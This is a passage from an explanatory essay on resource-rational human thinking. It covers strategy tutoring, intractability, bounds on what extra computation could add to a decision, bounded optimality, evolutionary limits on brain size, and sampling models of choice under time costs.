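For the web with equal stakes, the researchers built a new tutor, because the best strategy there is much more complicated. Only 17% of the tutored group learned to use something close to it, although hardly anyone did without the tutor. Other people trained on the first web and then faced the flight plan or the road trip, which the same idea would solve. The training helped a good deal with the flight plan, which looks much like the web, and a little with the road trip, where people typed the names of cities into a search box. On the road trip, their advantage over people who had received feedback on their moves was too small to be reliable. Callaway and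 colleagues expect even less transfer outside the laboratory, because participants could guess that two tasks in the same experiment were related.

People also found it hard to adopt the strategy just from being shown it. In another experiment, neither information about what the best strategy would have done nor the waiting penalties made a significant difference alone, but together they raised scores from 75.8 to 87.5. People who had learned from the tutor to start from the end kept doing so in a new environment where it gave them no particular advantage, so they still had to learn when to use the strategy.

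Experts have improved in the same way. Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to grade more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The professionals chose better moves after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years. Some of this improvement may come from memorising the programs' openings rather than from better thinking, but either way the players now play better Go with the same brains.

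Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters through example positions. The grandmasters then did better on positions that called for those ideas. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is or whether it would help them win games. Still, the grandmasters had missed some good ways to play chess despite spending most of their lives looking for them.

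### Why the best heuristic is hard to find

In the grid of gambles, each of the 24 cells is either closed or shows one of about 1,000 payoffs, so a player's knowledge can take about 10^72 forms. A complete strategy has to specify what to do next in every one of them. Krueger and colleagues instead used a computer to search only among mixtures of three estimates. Even this search needed five million simulated rounds for each condition, whereas a participant played twenty rounds.

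Computer scientists call a problem intractable if the work of solving it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic machine could handle large cases. Krueger and colleagues accept that making resource-rational decisions is itself intractable, and conclude that people almost certainly can't do it perfectly.

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have made this kind of argument for years. With Wright and Wareham, she argued that saying people use heuristics cannot explain how they solve an intractable problem. If a fast heuristic solved the problem, the problem wouldn't be intractable, and if it doesn't, people are solving some other problem. Rich and colleagues extended the argument to evolution and learning. If assembling a good set of heuristics is intractable, attributing that work to either process doesn't explain how it gets done, because neither has a guaranteed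 way to do it.

These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular problem may be much easier. For the web with the largest stakes at the end, a nearly perfect strategy fits in one sentence, and most people found it within thirty rounds. Intractability is a reason to expect some shortfall in general, but we can't use it to predict how large the shortfall will be in a given task.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) examine a small version of the same difficulty in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*. Suppose a person wants to plan a path through a cluttered room while keeping as few obstacles in mind as possible. To know exactly whether she can safely ignore a chair, she has to compare her plan with the one she would make if she considered everything. That comparison requires the full calculation she was trying to avoid by simplifying the room.

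Their model avoids this by not searching for the best simplification. It starts with an almost empty picture of the room and simulates moving towards the goal. At each step it checks what lies just ahead on the simulated path, adds any obstacle in the way, and gradually drops from memory obstacles that no longer matter. Chen and colleagues tested the model on 40 randomly generated mazes, with a penalty for each planning step and each obstacle kept in mind. They compared it with planning with every obstacle, with a random selection of obstacles, and with the selection that best balances a good plan against a simple picture. The just-in-time method performed best across most of the penalties they tried. Planning with the best selection did better only when planning steps carried no penalty and keeping obstacles in mind carried a small one.

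People's behaviour also fits the just-in-time method better, at least in some tasks. Chen and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which participants had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to see them. In two of these, the just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with which obstacles people uncovered, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the model that makes the best selection. In an experiment that tested which obstacles people remembered afterwards, the two models were almost equally good.

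A benchmark that assumes people can find the right strategy or simplification without effort sets a standard no real brain could meet, and part of the shortfall it measures comes from the effort of working out what to do. But Chen and colleagues' model is only the best of four methods under most of the penalties they tried, so people who plan this way are not necessarily doing the best a brain could do.

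Lieder and Griffiths can reply to the argument from intractability that they expect people only to come close to the best heuristic they could have learned, not to match it. This answers anyone who takes the theory to predict perfection, but it makes the theory harder to test, because "close" could mean 95% of the best possible score or 57%. A nearly optimal heuristic may also be hard to find. Computers can quickly find good approximate solutions to some intractable problems, but for others, even getting reasonably close is intractable. Van Rooij has made this objection to other theories of the mind, in work with Kwisthout and Wareham. Researchers therefore have to determine separately for each task whether people come close.

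### What the size of the shortfall implies

Untutored people achieved 84% of the available advantage on the first planning web, 57% of the computer's points with gambles and 44% on the road trip. These figures aren't on a common scale, and part of the variation comes from what each benchmark leaves out. The 84% takes the number of clicks as given. Callaway and colleagues' untutored participants averaged only 59 on a similar web with the same values, where the score also depended on how much they chose to look. The two experiments differed in other ways, including what a click cost and what counted as zero, so this comparison is only suggestive.

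But it fits the other results. In the gambles experiment, about 60% of the loss came from guessing when it would have been better to look, or from opening too few cells. People watching the moving dots, by contrast, looked for too long. People seem fairly good at choosing what to think about next, but worse at choosing how much to think. If so, a faster brain won't help those who guess out of habit.

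People could achieve some of the available improvement by learning better strategies, without faster brains. In Callaway and colleagues' tests, ten rounds of practice with the tutor eliminated between about a seventh and three-quarters of the shortfall seen in the untutored group. The gain was large when the new problem resembled the practice problem and small when it didn't, so people would need separate training for each kind of decision.

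All of these benchmarks are also limited to a few operations. A participant can open a cell or a stop, or finish looking and choose. A real brain can run a vast number of other programs, including many that nobody has thought of. *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) gives the example of logarithms. In 1614, John Napier complained that multiplying and dividing long numbers was tedious, and offered a method that replaced those operations with addition and subtraction. Someone multiplying by hand in 1613 may have been using the best method anyone knew, but her brain could have carried out a far better one.

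Aenugu treats the search for such methods as a resource-rational choice of its own. Let *R* be the concepts a person already has and *r* a new one she might find. For a problem *X*, looking for *r* is worthwhile if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,C_{\text{discover}}(r) + C^{*}(X; R \cup \{r\})\,\right] < \mathbb{E}\left[\,C_{\text{solve}} \mid X, R\,\right]$$

The left side is the cost of discovering the new concept plus the lowest cost of solving the problem with it. The right side is the cost of continuing with the old concepts. Nobody knows these costs beforehand, and Aenugu suggests that boredom and frustration serve as rough signals that the old way takes too much effort. She supports the theory with episodes from the history of mathematics rather than experiments. The theory describes how people might find better strategies, but she doesn't measure how well they do it.

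The inequality does show why a strategy can go undiscovered for a long time even if it takes little effort to use. Whoever looks for it has to do all the work of discovering it, while everyone later only has to learn it. Napier's readers could multiply by adding only after someone had calculated the logarithm tables. Callaway and colleagues' participants needed ten rounds to learn a strategy that a computer had already worked out for them.

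## What does doing well within limits imply about doing without them?

A perfectly resource-rational person uses the best strategy her brain can run and always stops thinking at the right moment. This doesn't imply that more computing power would hardly help her, or that it would help her enormously. It does imply something weaker, which depends on whether she stops because more thought isn't worth the time and effort or because she can't think any more.

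The inequalities below each follow in a line or two of algebra from the definitions of V(c), the best expected result with c units of compute, and λ, the penalty for using one more unit. They don't come from Lieder and Griffiths or from Russell and Subramanian, and they don't rest on any experiment.

### When thinking has a price

Suppose she thinks for the amount *c\** that maximises V(c) − λc. Then no other amount *c* would leave her better off after she has paid for it:

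$$V(c) - \lambda c \;\le\; V(c^{*}) - \lambda c^{*}$$

Moving the costs to one side gives a limit on what more thinking could add to the decision:

$$V(c) - V(c^{*}) \;\le\; \lambda\,(c - c^{*})$$

In words, extra thinking can't improve her decision by more than it would have cost her. If it could, she should have done it.

Say she values her time at $20 an hour and stops after ten minutes, which have cost her $3.33. The table shows the most that further thought could add.

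| Total thinking, compared with her ten minutes | Time it would take her | Most it could add |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 minutes | $3.33 |
| 10 times | 1 hour 40 minutes | $30 |
| 1,000 times | about a week without sleep | $3,330 |
| 1,000,000 times | about 19 years without sleep | $3.3 million |

The bound is tight for small increases. If the returns curve is smooth, its slope where she stops is exactly λ, so one more minute would improve her decision by nearly the 33 cents it costs. For large increases, the bound is almost uninformative. The last row shows only that 19 years of thought about this decision would be worth no more than $3.3 million, which we could probably have guessed without it.

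Two invented cases show how much the value of further thinking can vary even when the best time to stop is the same. In the first, each doubling of her thinking time adds $2.31, so thinking a thousand times longer, about a week instead of ten minutes, adds $23. The second is the same except that a week of thinking also uncovers an option worth another $3,000. She should stop after ten minutes in both cases, since a week of her time costs more than $3,000. But a machine that could do the same week of thinking for a few cents would gain $23 in the first case and $3,023 in the second. We can't tell which case we're in from seeing her stop at the right time.

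Sometimes the stakes limit the possible gain more tightly than the price of her time does. If she is choosing between two phones and the better one is worth $200 more to her, a better choice can gain her at most $200. The price of her time then sets the tighter limit only for up to about ten hours of extra thought.

The calculation also assumes that every minute of delay reduces utility by the same amount. Russell and Subramanian point out that, strictly speaking, this is never true, because utilities have a finite range and so losses can't continue at the same rate forever. They consider a constant rate a useful approximation for reasonably short times and small losses. For a delay of 19 years, we'd have to replace λ(c − c\*) with the utility she would actually lose by waiting.

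And the bound is only as reliable as the $20, which has to come from somewhere other than the ten minutes.

### When thinking gets cheaper

An agent with cheaper compute can gain even if its decisions don't improve. Suppose the price falls from λ to λ′. The agent could think for the same *c\** units as before, make the same decision, and keep the difference. If it chooses a new amount *c′* instead, it must do at least that well. There is also an upper limit, because at the old price *c′* was no better than *c\**. So the agent's gain, after it has paid for its thinking, lies between two savings:

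$$(\lambda - \lambda')\,c^{*} \;\le\; \text{gain} \;\le\; (\lambda - \lambda')\,c'$$

The formula's lower bound is the saving on the thinking the agent did before, and its upper bound is the saving on the thinking it does now. For the player who went from three looks at 50 cents each to five looks at 25 cents each, the gain should be between 75 cents and $1.25 by the formula, and she gained 95 cents.

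If thinking becomes a thousand times cheaper for the woman in our example, she gains at least about $3.33 per decision, and possibly no more. If she then chooses to think ten times as long, she gains at most about $33, and if she thinks a thousand times as long, at most about $3,330. So if an agent with very cheap compute stops early, and it's a good judge of when to stop, there wasn't much left to gain by continuing.

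Experimenters can use the same reasoning to measure part of a returns curve. Suppose a person thinks for 10 minutes when her time costs $20 an hour and for 25 minutes when it costs $5. If she chose well both times, the extra 15 minutes improved her decision by at least $1.25 and at most $5. Testing more prices narrows these bounds. But this method only covers amounts of thinking that people do, and we want to know about amounts thousands or millions of times larger.

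### When thinking has a hard limit

If a person is optimal only in Lieder and Griffiths's broader sense, which takes the brain's capacity as fixed, that does not limit how much better a system with more capacity could do.

Russell and Subramanian's toy agent shows why. With a deadline of 6 seconds, it should run its 5-second procedure, which earns 0.5, whether the 7-second procedure would earn 0.51 or a million. If the agent instead had no deadline but lost 0.05 per second, and it still rightly preferred the 5-second procedure, we could conclude that the 7-second one earned at most 0.6. The deadline works like a penalty that becomes infinite after 6 seconds, so the agent's choice puts no upper limit on what it could gain with more time.

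*Less is More* (2025), a discussion of natural intelligence, distinguishes two limits on human thinking, computing time and computing power. Energy constraints restrict how much information people can hold in mind at once and how fast their neurons can operate. A person can usually find another ten minutes for an important decision, but she can't enlarge her working memory. When she stops after ten minutes, we therefore learn something about what more minutes would be worth with the memory she has, but not about what the same ten minutes would be worth with ten times the memory.

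Lieder and Griffiths explicitly hold the brain's constraints fixed when they derive the best mechanism. They note that things such as brain development and exhaustion can change the constraints, and that the analysis may have to be redone after a large enough change. Giving the agent a thousand times the capacity would surely count as a large change.

### When people fall short of their own best

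So far the person in the example has had no shortfall. Real people do, and it adds directly to the bound. Suppose she thinks for *c₀* units, achieves a result *R*, and ends up *s* worse off, after costs, than she could have been. Then

$$V(c) - R \;\le\; \lambda\,(c - c_0) + s$$

The person with the anchor loses 2 units per step and should adjust eleven times, but she stops after three. With eight more steps, she would lose 16 units and improve her estimate by 42.6, so she is now 26.6 units worse off than she could be. That shortfall is *s*. Without it, the bound on her improvement would be 16, which is too low; with it, the bound is exactly 42.6. Since *s* can be any size, we can't say how much a person would gain from more thinking until we know how well she already thinks.

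Russell and Subramanian offer a way to measure this kind of shortfall in machine speed rather than in money. They borrow the idea from the theory of algorithms, where a method counts as optimal if its running time is within a constant factor of the best possible on large problems. Their version, asymptotic bounded optimality, asks whether a program would match the best one if it had a machine faster by a constant factor. Formally, a program *l* has this property on a machine *M* if

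$$\exists\, k, n_0 \;\; \forall\, l', n: \quad n > n_0 \;\Rightarrow\; V^{*}(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\ge\; V^{*}(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is the original machine running *k* times faster or with *k* times the memory, and *V\** is a program's result in the worst environment of complexity *n*. So when *n* is large enough, *l* on the faster machine does at least as well in the worst case as any program *l′* on the original one. Russell and Subramanian would be happy with such a program unless *k* were enormous. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because these programs determine their own running time.

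They illustrate the idea with the same three procedures and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The original machine can average at most 0.25, for example by running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one. They also construct a "universal" program that doesn't depend on how the deadline is distributed. It runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, in that order, until the deadline interrupts it. On a machine four times as fast, it is never behind the original machine's best program, and it averages about 0.55. They also tried the construction on a simulated mail sorter. With the fourfold speed-up, it sorted more letters, more accurately, than the best programs on the original machine, however often letters arrived.

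This result shows only that the universal program on the fast machine beats the best program on the *slow* machine. The best program for the fast machine would run the 7-second procedure straight away and average about 0.58. The universal program falls only slightly short of that here, but the gap can be much larger. If we add a fourth procedure that takes 20 seconds and earns 100, it never finishes on the slow machine, so the best possible average there is still 0.25, and the universal program still passes the test by beating it. On the fast machine, the new procedure takes 5 seconds and the best program averages 50.

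If human heuristics were asymptotically bounded-optimal with *k* = 4, people with brains four times as fast, using the same heuristics, could match the best that present brains can do. We would then know something about how far our heuristics fall short of that best, but not how much the limits themselves reduce performance, because the definition doesn't involve the best program for the faster brain.

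Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs should stay good over fairly wide variations in speed and size, as long as the machine is neither so small that a slight change alters the best design nor so powerful that it can compute the classically optimal decision. An agent with far more computation than a brain might well fall outside that range on some problems, and then there is little reason to expect the best program to resemble a human heuristic.

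### Why the brain has the limits it has

Someone might object that people would have evolved bigger or faster brains if these were worth having. In this argument, the brain itself is evolution's solution to an optimisation problem. The argument depends on that solution being a good one and on the problem not having changed.

The philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) take the objection seriously in *The Wisdom of Nature*. They ask why, if a proposed human enhancement would be so good for us, we haven't already evolved it. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer.

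The tradeoffs that limited brain size have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns. For most of human history food was often scarce, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. In rich countries food is now plentiful, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. A larger brain might therefore be useful today even if it would have done more harm than good on the savannah.

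Another answer is that evolution selected for surviving offspring, while people care about other things as well. Many people consider contraception an improvement, even though it reduces the number of offspring they have. Similarly, extra abstract thinking may help someone who wants to prove theorems much more than it would have helped her ancestors leave descendants.

The last answer is that evolution couldn't build the improvement or hasn't yet had time to. Bostrom and Sandberg think it unlikely that evolution could have produced high-performance silicon chips to assist neurons, however useful they might have been. Evolution also gets stuck when every small change lowers fitness. And it is slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

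The case of changed tradeoffs applies the bound on priced thinking to calories instead of dollars. If evolution set the size of the brain well, a slightly larger brain would have helped our ancestors about as much as having to find the extra food would have hurt them. This is informative about slightly larger brains. But a brain a thousand times larger would burn about 200 times as much energy as a whole human body does now, if its energy use grew in proportion, so the fact that evolution didn't build one is almost no evidence of how well it would think.

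But Bostrom and Sandberg's argument doesn't show that it would think much better, either. They use it to find improvements worth investigating, and someone still has to measure the benefits. They cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive capacity. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an updated version, puts it at about 0.4. Either figure describes ordinary differences between people, so we can't extrapolate from it to very different machines. Bostrom and Sandberg also urge caution where nobody understands the tradeoff. Sleep, for example, has functions that scientists poorly understand, so drugs that let people sleep less and think for more hours might have drawbacks beyond the need for a few more calories.

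The updated version also stresses that the demands on people's minds have changed. Natural selection had little opportunity to favour reading or formal mathematics specifically. A brain is bounded-optimal only relative to a set of expected problems, and the computer scientist Sanmay Das notes that it isn't obvious how to choose that set. A brain that makes the best possible use of its resources on a hunter-gatherer's problems could still use them very inefficiently when filling in a tax return.

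### Different limits, different problems

All the inequalities above compare more thinking with less thinking of the same kind. A machine that can perform other operations has a different returns curve, so we can't use the point where a person stops on her curve to predict what the machine would gain from even a small increase in compute.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that the distinctive features of human intelligence come from three limits. People have little time to react and learn, with less than a million hours of experience in a lifetime. They have a single brain with a fixed capacity, and they can't copy what is in it into another. The limits also make each other worse, since a person who is short of time can't make up for it by using a second brain.

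People therefore have to learn from few examples. An ancestor who had to see thousands of tigers before recognising one wouldn't have survived. Machines can often get more data instead. Griffiths estimates that the text used to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take one person over 5,000 years of continuous speech. And if a machine's experience can be copied to its successor, even an experience that destroys the machine might not be a bad outcome, because the successor can learn from it. People can't copy their experience this way, and teaching, language and science are partly ways of getting around that. Griffiths also points out that exploring is worth more to an agent that will live longer, because it has more opportunities to use what it finds. So two agents that think equally well might rightly make different choices in the same situation if one will live longer than the other.

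Sean Carroll, the physicist who interviewed Griffiths on the podcast Mindscape, observed that AIs also have constraints, though different ones from people. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with little power, a slow link to Earth and nobody to make its decisions for it. He would expect it to think in some of the ways that people do.

With enough computation, though, some familiar parts of human thinking become unnecessary. People divide a long task into subgoals because they can't plan all the way to the end. Griffiths argues that a sufficiently powerful machine doesn't need subgoals. He thinks this is why the moves of Go programs sometimes look alien to experts. A program may choose a move because it slightly improves the chances many moves later, even if it achieves nothing a human player would recognise as a goal. But the computing power required can be far out of reach, as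 it is for the whole of chess in Russell and Subramanian's example.

The Rubik's cube shows that a good method for people can differ from the best method available with far more computing power. Researchers have used a large amount of computation to show that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and they are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side, using a method that fits in a short booklet. A person who thought for longer might save a few moves but could never memorise the table. The computer's advantage of about 30 moves matters if the goal is to use as few moves as possible, but not if the goal is only to solve the cube.

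## How much do more samples improve a simple choice?

To find out what more thinking is worth, we need the returns curve for a particular problem, and a choice between two options is simple enough for us to work it out. Suppose a driver can get to the airport by the bridge or the tunnel and wants the route with less traffic. She can't check the traffic, but she can imagine how it might be this morning. If she imagines each possibility in proportion to how probable she thinks it is, each imagined morning is a sample from her beliefs.

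*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) argues that people should often draw only one sample before choosing, and that they often do something close to this.

### Signs that people draw few samples

In a study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, people predicted quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median prediction was close to the best anyone could make from the real distribution of baking times. But individual predictions varied a lot, and their spread roughly matched the spread of real total times for cakes that have already baked for 45 minutes. If everyone had worked out the best prediction, their answers would have been about the same. It looks as though each person thought of one or a few possible baking times and based their answer on those.

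Goodman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the answers of more than 100 people who had learned to sort objects into two categories. As a group, these people sorted new objects almost exactly as predicted by a model that averaged over every possible sorting rule. But each person seemed to have picked one or a few rules and applied them to all seven test objects.

People also give different answers when they estimate the same quantity twice, and their errors are less alike when more time passes between guesses. Someone who had used everything she knew for her first guess would have little reason to change it.

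If people draw samples, they should draw more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this with 25 earlier experiments in which participants repeatedly bet on one of two options. If one option pays 70% of the time, the best policy is always to choose it, but many people choose it about 70% of the time, as they would if they drew one sample per bet. They estimated the number of samples from how often participants chose the better option. The estimate rose with the amount participants could gain by always choosing that option, with a correlation of 0.61 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.81). This is only indirect evidence, because people who learned the task better when they were well paid would also seem to be drawing more samples.

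Vul and colleagues think some decisions work differently. People often come much closer to the ideal in vision and movement, and they seem to use many more samples when they judge similarity or probability.

### Letting the majority decide

In Vul and colleagues' model, the driver draws *k* samples and takes whichever route is faster in most of them. Let *p* be the probability, given everything she believes, that the more promising route really is faster, and let *q* be the chance that most of her samples favour that route. She then chooses correctly with probability

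$$q\,p + (1-q)(1-p)$$

The second term covers the cases where her samples mislead her but she gets lucky. This is like flipping a possibly biased coin a few times and then betting on the next flip. Practice flips don't help if the coin is fair, and one is enough if it always lands heads. Extra flips help most between these extremes. With *p* at 75%, one sample gives her a 62.5% chance of being right, while unlimited samples give her 75%.

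She doesn't know *p* beforehand, so Vul and colleagues average over all its possible values, treating them as equally likely. They present the averages as graphs. The formulas and numbers below are calculated from their model.

If *h* of *k* flips of such a coin have come up heads, the chance that the next will be heads is (*h* + 1)/(*k* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Every number of heads from 0 to *k* is equally likely beforehand. When *k* is odd, the majority is therefore equally likely to be any size from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*, which averages (3*k* + 1)/4. Putting this average into Laplace's rule gives the driver's average accuracy:

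$$A(k) = \frac{\frac{3k+1}{4} + 1}{k+2} = \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

A random guess is right 50% of the time. One sample raises this to 66.7%, three samples to 70%, and 99 samples to 74.75%. The ceiling is 75%, because more samples don't add to what she knows about the traffic. The first sample provides two-thirds of everything that sampling could ever add, and the next 98 together add about eight percentage points. (An even number of samples does no better than the odd number just below it.)

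Deciding from one sample gets 89% as many choices right as unlimited thought. But if a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, the average gain per choice is 0.33 with one sample, two-thirds of the 0.50 possible with unlimited thought.

### When one sample is enough

Drawing samples takes time that she could spend on other decisions. Suppose that acting on a decision takes *r* times as long as drawing a sample, and that she gains 1 for a right choice and loses 1 for a wrong one. Her average net reward, in the time that one action takes, is

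$$R(k) = \frac{k+1}{2(k+2)} \cdot \frac{r}{r+k}$$

The first fraction is her average reward per decision, and the other is the number of decisions she completes in that time. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best number of samples is about

$$k^{*} = \sqrt{r-1} - 1$$

Since *k* must be an odd whole number, one sample is best until *r* reaches 9. This agrees with Vul and colleagues' finding that one sample is best for ratios below about 10. They think ratios near 10 are reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they call this speculation.

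If wrong choices carry no penalty, she should think even less. By the same method, a random guess is best until acting takes three times as long as drawing a sample, and one sample is best from there until acting takes 39 times as long. Vul and colleagues put the first threshold at two. They also considered people who stop as soon as their samples clearly favour one option. Stopping this way is more efficient, but it hardly changes the best average number of samples.

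All of this depends on her having other decisions to make. If she has only one and a free afternoon, she might as well keep sampling until she is close to 75%.

### Thinking a thousand times faster

Suppose the driver thinks faster but driving takes as long as before. The table starts with a case where acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample.

| Speed of thinking | Action-to-sample ratio *r* | Best number of samples | Accuracy | Net reward per unit of action time |
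|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 5 | 1 | 66.7% | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 50 | 7 | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| 100 times | 500 | 21 | 73.9% | 0.46 |
| 1,000 times | 5,000 | 69 | 74.6% | 0.49 |

When she thinks a thousand times faster, she makes eight more right choices in every hundred and her net reward rises by 75%. If she kept to one sample, her net reward would rise only to 0.33, because she would save time but choose no better. About a quarter of the gain therefore comes from saving time and the rest from drawing more samples. More than half of the total gain comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. A further million-fold increase could add almost nothing, since her net reward can't exceed 0.50.

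If acting speeds up a thousand times as well, *r* stays at 5. She should still draw one sample per decision, and she is still right 66.7% of the time. She now makes a thousand times as many decisions and earns a thousand times as much, provided there are that many decisions to make. A company answering customers' questions might have that many, but a person choosing a route to the airport doesn't.

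These figures also depend on the assumption that every value of *p* is equally likely, which includes many easy choices and near ties. If the better route instead always has a 70% chance of being faster, three samples are best at the original speed, and she is right 61% of the time. Thinking a thousand times faster brings her close to 70% and raises her net reward from 0.14 to about 0.40. Her reward nearly triples because extra samples help with every decision in this case.

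### More than two options

Vul and colleagues repeated the analysis for choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, only one of them correct. One sample is still best over a wide range of times per sample. But when samples are quick to take, the best number rises faster if there are more options, to as many as 75 within the range they tested. This also gives a reason for the Hick–Hyman law, the long-established finding that response times grow with the logarithm of the number of options. In the model, the best number of samples grows in the same way, while accuracy falls, as it does in people who set their own pace.

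Stopping after one sample sacrifices a larger share of the achievable accuracy when there are more options. If every way of dividing the probability among *N* options is equally likely, a choice based on one sample is right with probability 2/(*N* + 1). With unlimited samples, the probability rises to (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*)/*N*.

| Options | Random guess | One sample | Unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
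| 2 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 22.2% | 34.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 6.1% | 12.7% |

With two options, unlimited samples produce one-eighth more right answers than a single sample does. With 32 options, they produce about twice as many.

Some decisions have a continuous range of answers, such as how hard to throw a ball of paper at a bin. Vul and colleagues point out that aiming helps if the bin is across the room, but is useless if the bin is at the foot of the Empire State Building and unnecessary if it is just below your hand. In their model, it is worth taking up to 70 samples for a moderately difficult throw if each sample takes little time, but only one for almost any other throw.

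### Rare disasters

So far, every mistake has been equally bad. Outcomes are sampled in proportion to their probability, so a few samples will usually miss a rare event, however serious it is. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use the example of Russian roulette. Suppose surviving is worth 1, for the thrill, and dying is worth minus one billion. A person who imagines a single outcome will probably imagine surviving, and so will play. He would need to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse at least 99.99% of the time.

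The problem is much worse when the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance, as it might for someone riding a motorcycle without a helmet. On the same scale, her expected loss from the ride is 1,000. But she would need almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of imagining the disaster once. With a thousand samples, her chance is 0.1%, so thinking a thousand times faster would hardly help.

A different way of sampling helps far more. Statisticians use a method called importance sampling, in which they deliberately draw some possibilities too often and then give them less weight in the average. Lieder and colleagues asked which possibilities a person should draw too often if she can draw only a few. The error in her estimate has two parts, a systematic bias and random scatter. As she draws more samples, the squared bias shrinks faster than the scatter, so they look for the method with the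 least scatter. It is to draw each outcome *o* with a probability proportional to

$$p(o)\,\cdot\,|u(o) - \bar{u}|$$

Here *u(o)* is what she would gain or lose from the outcome and *ū* is what she expects to gain on average. She doesn't know *ū* because she is still trying to estimate it, so Lieder and colleagues suggest that she use the average from similar past decisions. Extreme outcomes then come to mind more often than their probability warrants. A single sample drawn this way will be the motorcycle accident more than 99.8% of the time.

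The method also helps with ordinary bets. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning $99 and a 90% chance of losing $1, and the alternative is $1 for certain. The ticket is worth $9 on average. Someone who draws two imagined outcomes according to their probabilities will choose the ticket only 19% of the time. Lieder and colleagues calculate that she will choose it 84% of the time if the two samples are weighted towards extreme outcomes.

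This method distorts the estimate. With one sample, the roulette player almost always imagines dying and values playing at minus one billion, when the true value is about minus 167 million. He would need around 200 million samples before he could expect to imagine surviving even once and begin to correct his estimate. The extra computation would improve his estimate but not his decision, because he should refuse to play either way.

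Lieder and colleagues think this could be why people overestimate how often dramatic events happen. They asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and analysed the answers of the 78 who paid attention. The more extreme people judged an event to be, the more they overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by about half. But murder's rarity could also explain its overestimate, because an estimate of something very rare can be far too high but only slightly too low. Lieder and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment by Ludvig and colleagues, in which people overestimated the frequency of extreme outcomes compared with moderate ones that had occurred equally often.

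### The cost of a correct sample

The calculations above treat a sample as a small, fixed amount of thought. But Vul and colleagues use the word to mean an exact, independent draw from everything a person believes, and they expect each draw to be rather slow. In the anchoring model, for example, a person needed many small adjustments before her estimate was a random draw from her beliefs, and she usually did best to stop sooner.

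For some problems, drawing even one correct sample may be infeasible. Suppose someone has filled in a sudoku grid at random and shows you a third of the numbers. Only grids that fit those numbers are possible, so to draw one sample of the full grid, you have to solve the sudoku.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij make the objection mentioned earlier, that approximating an intractable calculation can be intractable too. Their main example is finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations. Computer scientists have proved that finding this explanation is intractable in general, as is finding one almost as probable, or even one whose probability exceeds some fixed level. These proofs don't cover drawing samples, but Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian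 Networks* that estimating probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general.

Kwisthout and colleagues want researchers to identify the problems on which quick approximations work. For example, finding the most probable explanation becomes tractable when the network of causes and effects is sufficiently tree-like.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) identifies another case where sampling works. An investor may know how a company's condition, bookkeeping and auditors produce its annual report, but not how likely each condition was to produce the report she is reading. If her best action depends on the company's condition, then under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find it, even if there are only two possible reports. But if the number of possible reports is limited and she is content to do well on average, with high probability,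 she can simulate the process many times for each condition, count how often her report comes up, and choose accordingly. Each simulation is easy because it runs forwards, from the company's condition to the report.

The number of simulations she needs to be sure of this grows with the number of possible reports and with the square of the precision she wants. To guarantee 99% of the best possible payoff instead of 90%, she needs about a hundred times as many. By contrast, the driver's average shortfall is 1/(4(*k* + 2)), so roughly ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller.

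Faster thinking can bring much larger gains when samples are slow to draw. Suppose one sample takes the driver 200 times as long as acting on it. Thinking a thousand times faster raises *r* from 0.005 to 5 and increases her net reward per unit of action time 167-fold, although she still draws one sample per decision and is right just as often. If she previously had to choose before she could finish one sample, her accuracy also rises, from 50% to 66.7%. Samples may be similarly slow in many problems that require search or planning, where more computing power can help much more than it does in a choice between two routes.

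### Two samples or two memories

The driver can gain from more samples only if she knows more than one sample reveals. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, doubt that people know that much. In their model, a person remembers just two baking times. When someone tells her that a cake has been in the oven for 45 minutes, she predicts its total baking time using the shortest remembered time that is at least 45 minutes. If neither is long enough, she adds 30% to the 45 minutes.

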